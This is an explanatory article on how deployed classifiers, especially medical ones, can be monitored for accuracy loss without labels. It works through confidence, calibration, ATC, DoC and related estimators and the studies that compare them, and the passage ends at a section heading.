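# Confidence, disagreement and out-of-distribution scores as alarms for performance loss in deployed AI

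## What are these alarms, and why are they used?

A label-free alarm is a rule that warns of a rise in a deployed AI model's error rate without access to the correct answers. It relies on quantities that a computer can calculate immediately: how confident the model's predictions are, how often a second model predicts something else, and how unlike the training data an input looks. Most such rules are for classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. Much of the applied evidence comes from medicine, but the methods also apply to any predictor whose predictions take a long time to check.

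Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to flag chest X-rays for possible pneumonia. Before release, its developers tested it on labelled images (part of the source data) and found 90 percent of its predictions correct. The hospital then replaces its X-ray machine, and the new images (the deployment data) have sharper edges and a different contrast. Nobody at the hospital can tell whether the classifier is still right 90 percent of the time. Some patients go on to have a CT scan or a laboratory test, but those results arrive over weeks. Patients whom the software and the doctor both cleared mostly go home, and if one of them had early pneumonia and recovered, the mistake will never be recorded. The hospital could pay a radiologist to re-read a sample, but with 100 images the standard error of the measured accuracy is three percentage points, so the re-reading could easily miss a fall from 90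 to 87 percent.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives general reasons why labels may be unavailable after deployment. Labels cost money, many need human judgement, and some models predict events that have not happened yet. One of the paper's test models predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so even with perfect records, a prediction of survival can't be confirmed until the 14 days have passed.

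Models get worse in use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), describes a test of four models on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models predicted, at emergency admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. They stayed effective for more than a year after training and then slowly declined. Staff can overlook a slow decline because no single day looks wrong.

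### Kinds of shift, and harmless change

A distribution shift is any difference between the source data and the deployment data. Here, X is the input, such as an image, and Y is its correct label. Guan and colleagues classify shifts by which probability changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, developers might train a model on elderly patients and a hospital might then use it on younger ones, while doctors diagnose both groups by the same rules.

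Under prevalence shift, which many papers call label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. For example, more people are ill, but ill patients look the same as before. An outbreak has this effect, and moving a model from a hospital where 10 percent of patients have sepsis to one where 20 percent do has roughly the same effect. Guan and colleagues expect the model to underpredict risk after such a move. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. The overall odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and under pure prevalence shift each patient's odds rise by the same factor. If a previously accurate model still assigns a patient a risk of 30 percent, the patient's actual risk is now 49 percent.

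Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). New clinical guidelines can cause it by reclassifying laboratory values from healthy to diseased. When nothing else changes, the distribution of inputs stays the same, which is the clearest reason why unlabelled data alone cannot determine the error rate.

In practice, different kinds of change tend to occur together. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine to open a lung clinic, the images will change and the share of ill patients will rise at the same time.

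A shift does not always make a model less accurate. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the X-ray classifier is right for 95 percent of patients under 60 and 85 percent of older ones, and that the source data held equal numbers of each, for 90 percent overall. If four-fifths of the patients are now under 60, accuracy rises to 93 percent. If four-fifths are now over 60, it falls to 87 percent. The age mix has changed by the same amount in both cases, so a statistical test that compares only ages would sound an alarm in both. Only the second change is a performance loss, meaning a real rise in error on the deployment data. Nguyen and colleagues define the monitor's task as sounding an alarm when the inputs have changed and the model does worse on them, and staying silent when the inputs have changed but the model still does well. They want silence in the second case because each needless alarm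 can interrupt a service that was working.

### From raw outputs to confidence

A neural network classifier ends in a list of raw numbers, one for each class, which engineers call logits. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

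Say the X-ray classifier has three classes, and one image yields a logit of 2 for pneumonia, 1 for fluid around the lung and 0 for normal. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts pneumonia, and its confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is 0.67.

Entropy is calculated from every probability in the list, not only the largest. The formula is H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, which gives 0.83 for this image. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability and 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) if all three classes were equally likely. With two classes, ranking inputs by entropy always gives the reverse of ranking them by confidence. With more classes this may not hold, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

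The softmax formula does not guarantee that predictions with confidence 0.67 are correct 67 percent of the time. Training pushes confidence towards the true frequency, and calibration is how closely the two match. In a well-calibrated classifier, 80 percent of the predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a developer sorts labelled predictions into groups of similar confidence and finds the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

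For example, a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of those (85 percent) are correct. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70, and 30 of those (75 percent) are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and the ECE counts both errors. Over all 100 predictions, these errors partly cancel, so the average confidence (0.85) and the accuracy (0.81) differ by only 0.04.

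Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct the confidence. The developer divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With T = 2, the logits above become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predictions and accuracy do too. The developer picks the T that makes the correct labels of some held-out source data most probable. Those labels come from the old X-ray machine, and the best T for the new one may be different.

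Unlike calibration, which depends on the values of the scores, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on their order. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose the positives are the classifier's mistakes, and lower confidence counts as a higher score. Two mistakes have confidences of 0.55 and 0.80, and three correct predictions have 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. The mistake has the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a mistake and a correct prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. To interpret a reported AUROC, a reader needs to know what the positives are. They may be ill patients, wrong predictions or images from another hospital, and a high value for one of these implies little about the others.

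A model can become poorly calibrated while still ranking cases as well as before. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury, in which the models continued to rank patients by risk equally well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates. A hospital that tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed this drift.

### The signals

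Confidence requires the least extra computation of these signals, since the classifier already computes it. A monitor can track average confidence or average entropy over recent inputs. Guan and colleagues list both among the outputs that developers can watch without labels, along with how often the model predicts each class. Confidence is useful only to the extent that the classifier is less confident when it is wrong.

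Measuring disagreement requires at least one more model for the same task. Two models disagree on an input when they predict different classes, and the disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which they do. If they disagree on 12 of 100 X-rays, the rate is 12 percent. The second model may be another member of a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions developers average and compare. When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but two models that learned the same mistake will agree on it, so disagreement misses that error. Nguyen and colleagues therefore claim only that disagreement tracks a model's decline under certain assumptions about how the data changed.

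In its simplest form, an out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how unlike the source data an input appears, without using the model's prediction. One version takes the list of numbers a network uses internally to describe an image and computes its distance from the lists for the nearest source images. Such scores suit what Guan and colleagues call data anomalies, which are single inputs far outside the range of the training data, such as an unreadable image or an extreme laboratory value. The researchers warn that one such input can produce a confident wrong prediction, which a confidence score would not reveal. However, an unfamiliar input is not necessarily difficult. An X-ray with a new manufacturer's logo in the corner may get a high OOD score and still be diagnosed correctly.

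### One case, one batch or a stream

Developers use these signals for three different jobs, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

One use of these alarms is to flag individual cases. The hospital might send every X-ray that the model classifies with confidence below 0.6 to a senior radiologist. Wrong predictions only need to rank below right ones for this use, so researchers report an AUROC for detecting errors.

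Another use is to estimate accuracy on a batch, such as the share of last week's 2,000 X-rays that the classifier got right. Researchers judge the estimate by its distance from the true accuracy. If a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every image and is right nine times in ten, its average confidence matches its accuracy exactly. But its scores are useless for flagging, because they give no reason to check one image before another, and their AUROC for errors is 0.5. Conversely, a classifier that gives all its mistakes a confidence of 0.96 and all its correct predictions 0.99 ranks them perfectly, but if only 70 percent of its predictions are correct, its average confidence overstates its accuracy by 28 points.

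The remaining task is to decide, over time, when to raise an alarm. With labels, the monitor could follow a simple rule from Guan and colleagues and raise an alarm when accuracy in the current window of data falls below the accuracy measured before release by more than a set margin. Without labels, it compares some other quantity, such as average entropy, with its value in a reference period, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. That quantity does not have to estimate accuracy, but it must change when accuracy falls and stay stable otherwise.

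Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a daily check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 97 percent. A higher threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but lengthens the detection delay, the time between the start of a performance loss and the alarm.

### Duties to monitor after release

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI much as it regulates other devices. Makers must report adverse events and run a quality system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA's advice on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a top priority for fiscal 2027.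 The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which closed on 1 December 2025, invited makers to describe how they detect changes in inputs, outputs and real-world performance, but the agency stressed that the document was not guidance. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, under a written plan. The European Commission's *Article 72*, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, leaves the choice of method open and gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the plan. Article 72 applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only parts of Chapter III. However, the article has providers check their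 systems against Chapter III requirements, so it probably has little practical force until the high-risk rules apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, that happens on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, including many medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

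## How is confidence turned into an accuracy estimate?

Several estimators convert a classifier's confidences on a batch of deployment data into a single accuracy estimate. The three simplest need only the classifier's outputs and a labelled validation set, source data the developers kept out of training. Suppose the X-ray classifier got 900 of 1,000 validation images right, with an average confidence of 0.94. On last week's images from the new machine, its average confidence was 0.88.

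### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The most direct estimate is the average confidence itself:

estimated accuracy = C_D = (1/m) Σᵢ maxₖ pₖ(xᵢ)

Here m is the number of deployment images, and maxₖ pₖ(xᵢ) is the classifier's confidence on image i. For the X-rays, the estimate is 88 percent. This method assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. If so, its average confidence must equal its overall accuracy.

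However, the match must hold on the deployment data, and without new labels the developers can check it only on source data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes how detectors often assign high confidence to the wrong class when radar echoes differ from those in training, so average confidence overstates accuracy. The X-ray classifier was already overconfident by four points on the validation images, so the 88 percent estimate is probably too high.

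Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a correction that they called difference of confidences (DoC). It subtracts the fall in average confidence from the accuracy on source data:

estimated accuracy = A_S − (C_S − C_D)

A_S is the accuracy on the validation set and C_S is the average confidence there. The X-ray estimate becomes 0.90 − (0.94 − 0.88) = 0.84. The formula can also be written as C_D + (A_S − C_S), which is the average confidence on the new images plus a fixed correction, here minus four points. DoC is therefore exact if the classifier is as overconfident on the new images as on the validation set. If it is more overconfident on the new images, the DoC estimate is also too high.

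Guillory and colleagues tested both estimates on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 12 network designs and six natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 points, compared with 9.2 for average confidence and 7.2 for DoC. They reduced the error to 5.0 points by fitting a regression on artificially corrupted images to predict the loss of accuracy from the fall in confidence. This version needs labelled examples of shifted data, and it was still wrong by 38.9 points on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

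The same experiments show that artificial corruptions can be a misleading test. Another method used the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal features. It tied with the fitted DoC on corruptions not used to fit either method, with an error of 3.9 points, but did worse than plain average confidence on the natural shifts.

### Average thresholded confidence

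Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed counting confident predictions instead of averaging their confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has two steps. The first finds a threshold t for which the share of validation cases above t equals the validation accuracy:

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) > t] = A_S

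The second applies the same threshold to the m deployment cases:

estimated accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) > t]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score s can be the confidence or the negative entropy, since both are higher when the classifier's predicted probability is concentrated on one class.

The X-ray classifier was right on 90 percent of the 1,000 validation images, so the threshold t must be set so that 100 of them fall below it. This is the 10th percentile of confidence, say 0.71. If 22 percent of the new images have a confidence below 0.71, the ATC estimate is 78 percent. The same outputs have now produced estimates of 88, 84 and 78 percent, and we would need labels for the new images to know which is closest.

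Some predictions below ATC's threshold can be correct. Of those 100 validation images, the classifier might have misclassified 60 and labelled the other 40 correctly but with low confidence. It made 100 mistakes in all, so another 40 must lie above the threshold. The 40 correct predictions below the threshold offset the 40 mistakes above it, so the number of images below the threshold still equals the total number of mistakes.

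The estimate stays accurate on new data if the number of correct predictions below the threshold still equals the number of mistakes above it. Of 1,000 new images, 220 fall below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 78 percent. Suppose that 70 of those 220 are classified correctly and 150 are not. If there are also 70 mistakes above the threshold, the classifier has made 220 mistakes in total and the estimate is exact. If there are 120 mistakes above it, the true accuracy is 73 percent and the estimate is five points too high.

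With two classes, ATC depends only on how confidence ranks the cases. Uniform overconfidence doesn't affect the estimate, because the threshold moves up with it. Temperature scaling also leaves the estimate unchanged, and the confidence and entropy versions of ATC give the same estimate. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the ranking of the cases, which may change the estimate.

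### What the 2022 tests found

Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on image and text classifiers. The artificial shifts were 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. The natural shifts included sketches of ImageNet objects, satellite photographs from later years and other regions, microscope images of cells from new experimental batches, and Amazon reviews by reviewers who were not in the training data.

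Another benchmark, BREEDS, groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and then changes which subclasses they contain between training and testing. For example, a model might be trained to recognize the class "dog" from some breeds and then tested only on others. BREEDS contains four such tasks.

The researchers measured the mean absolute error, which is the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy. These are some of the errors after temperature scaling on source data:

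| Source task and shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC with confidence | ATC with entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, natural | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, artificial | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), artificial | 11.91 | 11.08 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| Satellite images, natural | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Cell images, natural | 4.84 | 5.98 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
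| Amazon reviews, natural | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| BREEDS Entity-13, unseen subpopulations | 21.64 | 21.22 | 10.28 | 6.63 |
| BREEDS Entity-30, unseen subpopulations | 26.27 | 25.42 | 14.30 | 10.57 |
| BREEDS Living-17, unseen subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 14.49 | 11.39 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row, although its advantage on the cell images was under half a point. The 2022 paper reports that ATC's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

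Much of the error in raw average confidence came from poor calibration on the source data. On the natural ImageNet shifts, temperature scaling cut that error from 18.13 points to 6.02. Scaling did not always help ATC, though. On the artificial ImageNet shifts, it raised the error of the entropy version from 2.61 points to 4.89, and the confidence version did better there. Without deployment labels, a developer cannot be sure in advance which version will give the closer estimate.

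Unseen subpopulations are the more serious problem. The entropy version was wrong by 6.6 to 18.3 points on average for these groups, so a hospital could not rely on it to detect a five-point fall in accuracy. This kind of change is also realistic, since a hospital can start to see patients or disease variants that the training data did not contain.

Garg and colleagues also fitted DoC's regression on labelled shifted images from the familiar BREEDS subpopulations, then tested it on the unseen ones. ATC did not need these labels. DoC's average error per task fell from 22–30 points to 9–18 across the four tasks. The fitted DoC came within four points of ATC on three tasks and beat it slightly on Nonliving-26.

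### When the threshold carries over

To explain why one threshold can work on changed data, Garg and colleagues analysed a small artificial problem with two classes and two features. The first feature, x₁, is positive for one class and negative for the other, so it completely determines the label. The second, x₂, is either +1 or −1 and usually has the same sign as the label, but this association is spurious. For X-rays, x₁ might describe a shadow on the lung, while x₂ records whether the image came from a portable machine, which staff use mostly for sicker patients. The shift changes how often x₂ matches the label.

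A linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the class from the sign of the result. Its confidence increases as the result gets further from zero. Training on limited data typically gives some weight to the spurious feature, because that feature predicts the correct class most of the time.

Suppose, for example, that both weights are 1 and the size of x₁ varies evenly between 0.2 and 2.2. If x₂ matches the label, both features push in the same direction, so the prediction is right and the result is at least 1.2 away from zero. If x₂ does not match, it pulls the result by 1 in the wrong direction, and the prediction is wrong whenever the size of x₁ is below 1, which happens in 40 percent of the mismatched cases.

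Suppose 10 percent of the source cases are mismatched. The classifier is wrong on 4 percent of all cases, so ATC must set its threshold so that 4 percent fall below it. That threshold is a distance of 0.4 from zero. The cases within that distance are the mismatched ones in which the size of x₁ is between 0.6 and 1.4, and they too make up 40 percent of the mismatched group. No matched case comes that close to zero.

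Now the hospital starts using the portable machine regardless of how ill patients are, and half of all cases become mismatched. The error rate and the share of cases below the threshold both rise to 20 percent, because 40 percent of mismatched cases are still errors and 40 percent still fall below the threshold. ATC correctly estimates the new accuracy as 80 percent, and it would be correct for any other mix. Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result for every linear classifier that gives positive weight to the real feature. In their simulations, average confidence and DoC estimated accuracy incorrectly because the classifier was poorly calibrated.

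The result depends on x₁ keeping its range. Suppose the new cases are also less clear-cut, so that the size of x₁ runs only from 0.2 to 1.2. The model then gets 80 percent of the mismatched cases wrong, but only 60 percent of them fall below the threshold. If half of all cases are mismatched, the true accuracy is 60 percent, while the ATC estimate is 70 percent. Mistakes above the threshold and correct predictions below it no longer cancel out. The mistakes come from sizes of x₁ between 0.2 and 0.6, all of which still occur, but the correct predictions come from sizes between 1.0 and 1.4, and those above 1.2 no longer occur.

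In this example, the sign of x₁ still determines the label, so the shift is a pure covariate shift, and every new case lies within the range of the source data. The radar paper names covariate shift as the condition that average confidence and ATC require, but the toy model shows that covariate shift alone does not make ATC accurate. Garg and colleagues also prove that no estimator can work for every kind of shift.

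### Reweighting, class spread and transport

Other estimators use information that the three simple ones discard. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which weights each labelled source case by its frequency in the deployment data divided by its frequency in the source data. The estimate is the weighted accuracy on the source cases.

The earlier classifier was right for 95 percent of patients under 60 and 85 percent of older patients, and the source data had equal numbers of each. If four-fifths of the new patients are in the older group, each older source patient gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each younger one gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted accuracy is 87 percent, which is correct if accuracy within each age group has not changed.

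Under covariate shift, this method is sound whenever the source data cover the new inputs, so it could handle the shrunken range in the toy model. The weights are hard to find, however, because while patients are easy to count by age, it is difficult to estimate how often a particular X-ray would occur. Garg and colleagues used a simplified version that sorted cases into ten bands of confidence and weighted the bands. On natural ImageNet shifts its error was 6.50 points, slightly higher than that of average confidence after temperature scaling.

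Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, supplemented confidence with a measure of how evenly the predictions for a whole batch are spread across the classes. A classifier that performs badly on new data often puts most of the inputs into a few classes. On corrupted ImageNet images, the evenness of the predictions had a rank correlation with accuracy above 0.95 for each of four networks.

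To combine this evenness with confidence, the researchers arranged the predicted probabilities in a matrix P, with one row per image and one column per class. They then took its nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, and divided it by the largest value possible for a matrix of that size:

score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) × n)

where n is the number of images and k the number of classes. Suppose a two-class model makes four predictions, all with confidence 1. If it assigns two images to each class, the score is 1. If it assigns all four to the same class, the score is 0.71, although the average confidence is still 1. If it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 every time, the score is 0.5. A low score can therefore reflect either doubt or a collapse into one class. The score is not itself an accuracy. Converting it into one requires labelled test sets with known accuracies, from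 which a developer can fit a line.

Confidence optimal transport (COT) also estimates accuracy from the model's predicted probabilities. It finds the smallest total change that would turn these probabilities into definite labels with a given mix of classes. The change for each prediction is one minus the probability that the model gave the assigned class. One minus the average change can then serve as an accuracy estimate.

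For example, suppose a two-class model makes 100 predictions, all with confidence 0.9, and assigns 80 images to class A and 20 to class B. If the classes are expected to be equally common, COT must move 30 of the A predictions to B, and each of these adds 0.9 to the estimated number of errors. The other 70 predictions add 0.1 each, which gives a total of 34 errors and an accuracy estimate of 66 percent. Average confidence would give 90 percent. But if 80 percent of the new cases really belong to class A, the lower estimate is unjustified. COT needs a good estimate of the class mix, which is not available under prevalence shift.

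### Newer comparisons

ATC no longer comes out ahead in the 2025 and 2026 comparisons, but they measure success in different ways. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 label-free scores across several image tasks. It fitted a line relating each score to true accuracy and reported R², which is 1 when the line fits perfectly. Averaged over all set-ups, R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.971 for COT, 0.891 for ATC and 0.865 for DoC.

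ATC's results varied with the network. On one set of corrupted ImageNet images, its R² was 0.977 for ViT but only 0.409 for ConvNeXt, where the nuclear norm reached 0.967. On ImageNet-3D, which simulates fog, flash and blur using the depth of each scene, ATC did better, averaging 0.985 against the nuclear norm's 0.975.

R² is high when a score rises and falls with accuracy, even if its values are far off. An estimator that is always exactly 20 points too high has an R² of 1. R² therefore doesn't capture one advantage of ATC, which is that it produces an accuracy figure without the labelled shifted sets that the nuclear norm needs to fit its line. R² is more relevant to detecting changes in accuracy than to a hospital that wants to know this week's accuracy.

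In the same study, the researchers also tested whether the scores could rank different models on one new dataset. On Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images from five hospitals, they ranked 45 tumour-detection models on images from an unfamiliar hospital. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for ATC. On ImageNet, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.935 for the nuclear norm and 0.942 for ATC.

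Scores that reward an even spread of classes have a weakness in medicine, where most patients may not have the disease. Deng and colleagues made test sets in which some classes were much rarer than others. The nuclear norm and COT became less reliable when the rarest class had under 40 percent as many images as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy well.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adapts ATC to class imbalance by setting a separate threshold for each predicted class. Classifiers trained on unequal classes tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, so a single threshold suits neither. If the X-ray classifier is right on 95 percent of its "normal" predictions and 45 percent of its "pneumonia" predictions, the "normal"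 threshold is the 5th percentile of confidence among "normal" predictions, and the "pneumonia" threshold is the 55th percentile among "pneumonia" predictions. This method can also estimate recall and precision.

The team tested three image tasks, including skin lesions, under 197 shifts. Unlike Deng and colleagues, they reported mean absolute error, which was 7.33 points for average confidence after temperature scaling, 10.40 for DoC and 4.38 for ATC. Separate thresholds reduced ATC's error to 3.50, and adding class-specific temperature scaling reduced it to 2.93. The team also built an ensemble of three estimators for each task, which had an error of 3.09, compared with 4.86 for what the team calls the best existing method. The 4.86 is higher than the 4.38 reported for plain ATC, so the two averages probably do not cover the same set of estimators.

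Large changes in the class mix still caused large errors. When the test data contained only the two rarest of ten classes, the class-specific methods were wrong by 21.7 points on average, and the original versions by 27.0. Li and colleagues designed their method for changes of scanner, protocol or site that do not affect the patient population or the meaning of the labels. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

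These studies can't be combined into a single ranking, because Li and colleagues did not test the nuclear norm or COT, and Deng and colleagues did not report absolute errors. In both studies, plain ATC did better on average than average confidence and DoC, which makes it a reasonable baseline for new methods. Some of those methods also set a threshold on source data as ATC does. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), for example, sets one for a new score that combines the predictions of two models. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) claims results 30 to 70 percent better than its baselines, particularly for the more harmful shifts. But it defines error as the gap between the predicted probability and the true label, so its figures are not comparable with ATC's errors in estimating accuracy.

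## Does confidence fall when accuracy falls?

Average confidence and difference of confidences (DoC) both work only if confidence falls by about as much as accuracy does. DoC subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy, so its error is the difference between the two falls:

DoC estimate − true accuracy = (A_S − A_D) − (C_S − C_D)

The difference of confidences (DoC) method estimates accuracy on deployment data by taking accuracy on source data and subtracting the fall in average confidence between the two. If accuracy falls by 30 points and confidence by only 10, the estimate is 20 points too high. Researchers can measure both falls by running a classifier on labelled, shifted test data. The results depend heavily on the kind of shift.

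### New subtypes of familiar classes

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise broad categories, then tested them on subtypes missing from the training data, as in the BREEDS tasks. A new kind of bear is still a bear, so every test image belonged to one of the network's classes.

The team's largest task, here called ImageNet-25, has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in the training data and another 3,872 that appear only in the test data. The team also used Living-17 and Nonliving-26 from the BREEDS benchmark, a set of small photographs called CIFAR-100, and iNat-25, in which the categories are 25 biological orders and the new subtypes are species. They trained five network designs from scratch, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to the more recent ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. The table gives some of their results in percent, with the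 DoC estimate calculated from each.

| Task and network | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | DoC estimate for unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-25, AlexNet | 80.7 → 51.3 | 82.8 → 72.7 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet-25, ResNet-18 | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 81.2 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet-25, ResNet-50 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet-25, ViT-B/16 | 84.1 → 50.1 | 92.5 → 83.9 | 75.5 |
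| ImageNet-25, ConvNeXt-T | 91.3 → 61.3 | 95.4 → 86.7 | 82.6 |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 80.2 |
| Nonliving-26, ResNet-50 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 67.7 |
| iNat-25, ResNet-50 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 72.5 |

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, DoC would estimate accuracy at 79.9 percent when the true figure is 60.7, so an operator would expect about half as many errors as the classifier actually makes. The newer designs did no better on the three ImageNet-based tasks. ViT-B/16 had the largest mismatch on ImageNet-25 and Living-17, and ConvNeXt-T had the largest on Nonliving-26. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a second run gave similar mismatches.

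Confidence also became worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. With ResNet-50, the AUROC of confidence for detecting errors fell from 0.931 to 0.783 on ImageNet-25 and from 0.895 to 0.846 on iNat-25. This may help explain why average thresholded confidence (ATC), which depends on how confidence ranks cases, also gave poor estimates for unseen subpopulations in the 2022 tests.

Results varied widely between categories. The ImageNet-25 training data contained three subtypes of big cat, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.0 percent on those subtypes to 5.3 percent on new ones, where its expected calibration error (ECE) was 81 points. The training data contained 117 subtypes of dog, and accuracy fell only from 98.7 to 96.0 percent on new ones, with an ECE of 2 points. Across the 25 categories, the model tended to be less overconfident on new subtypes when it had trained on more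 subtypes (rank correlation −0.82).

To test the effect of variety alone, Su and colleagues raised the number of training subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of training images per category fixed. The gap in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes fell from 31 to 23 points. In the original experiment, overconfidence on new subtypes averaged 21.6 points across all categories and 10.2 across the half with more training subtypes. Developers can count subtypes before release, so the count is a warning sign that is easy to obtain, but it did not reliably predict which individual categories would fail.

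### The same loss of accuracy from damaged images

These mismatches might simply reflect the size of the accuracy losses. To check, Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, to pictures of the familiar subtypes. For each corruption, they found the strength that would lower ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the new subtypes had. Averaged over four tasks, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and new subtypes lowered it by 9.9. On ImageNet-25, the figures were 18.6 and 10.8.

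A fixed confidence threshold would therefore correspond to different accuracy losses under the two shifts. Suppose the developers of the ImageNet-25 classifier want an alarm for a 20-point loss of accuracy and use corrupted images to set it. Confidence falls by about 0.6 points for each point of accuracy lost to corruption, so if the relationship is roughly proportional, they will set the threshold at a 12-point fall in confidence. New subtypes could then lower accuracy by 30 points without triggering the alarm, because confidence falls by only 11 points. A five-point threshold would catch that loss, but it would also trigger the alarm for corruptions that reduce accuracy by only about eight points.

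### What recalibration and unfamiliarity scores added

Temperature scaling reduced the overconfidence, but much of it remained. The team fitted the temperature on held-out images of familiar subtypes. On new subtypes, this lowered ResNet-50's ECE from 21.7 to 17.8 points on ImageNet-25 and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNat-25. Vector scaling, a more flexible correction that adjusts each class separately, did slightly better on ImageNet-25 but worse on the other three tasks. On Living-17, ECE was 25.3 points after vector scaling, compared with 19.6 after temperature scaling.

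When the researchers instead fitted the temperature on labelled images of the new subtypes, the expected calibration error (ECE) dropped to between 2 and 5 points. But the same temperature made the network underconfident on familiar subtypes, raising their ECE to about 10 points. An operator would have to apply it only to images of new subtypes, but wouldn't know which images those were.

The team tried to find those images with three out-of-distribution (OOD) scores: low confidence, an energy score calculated from all the logits, and the distance from the image to the nearest class centre in the network's internal features. Here the AUROC measures how well a score ranks new subtypes above familiar ones. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, the AUROC was 0.72 for confidence, 0.71 for energy and 0.45 for distance. On the three ImageNet-based tasks, a confidence threshold that flagged 5 percent of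 familiar images caught only 12 to 16 percent of images of new subtypes.

### Satellite images under cloud and noise

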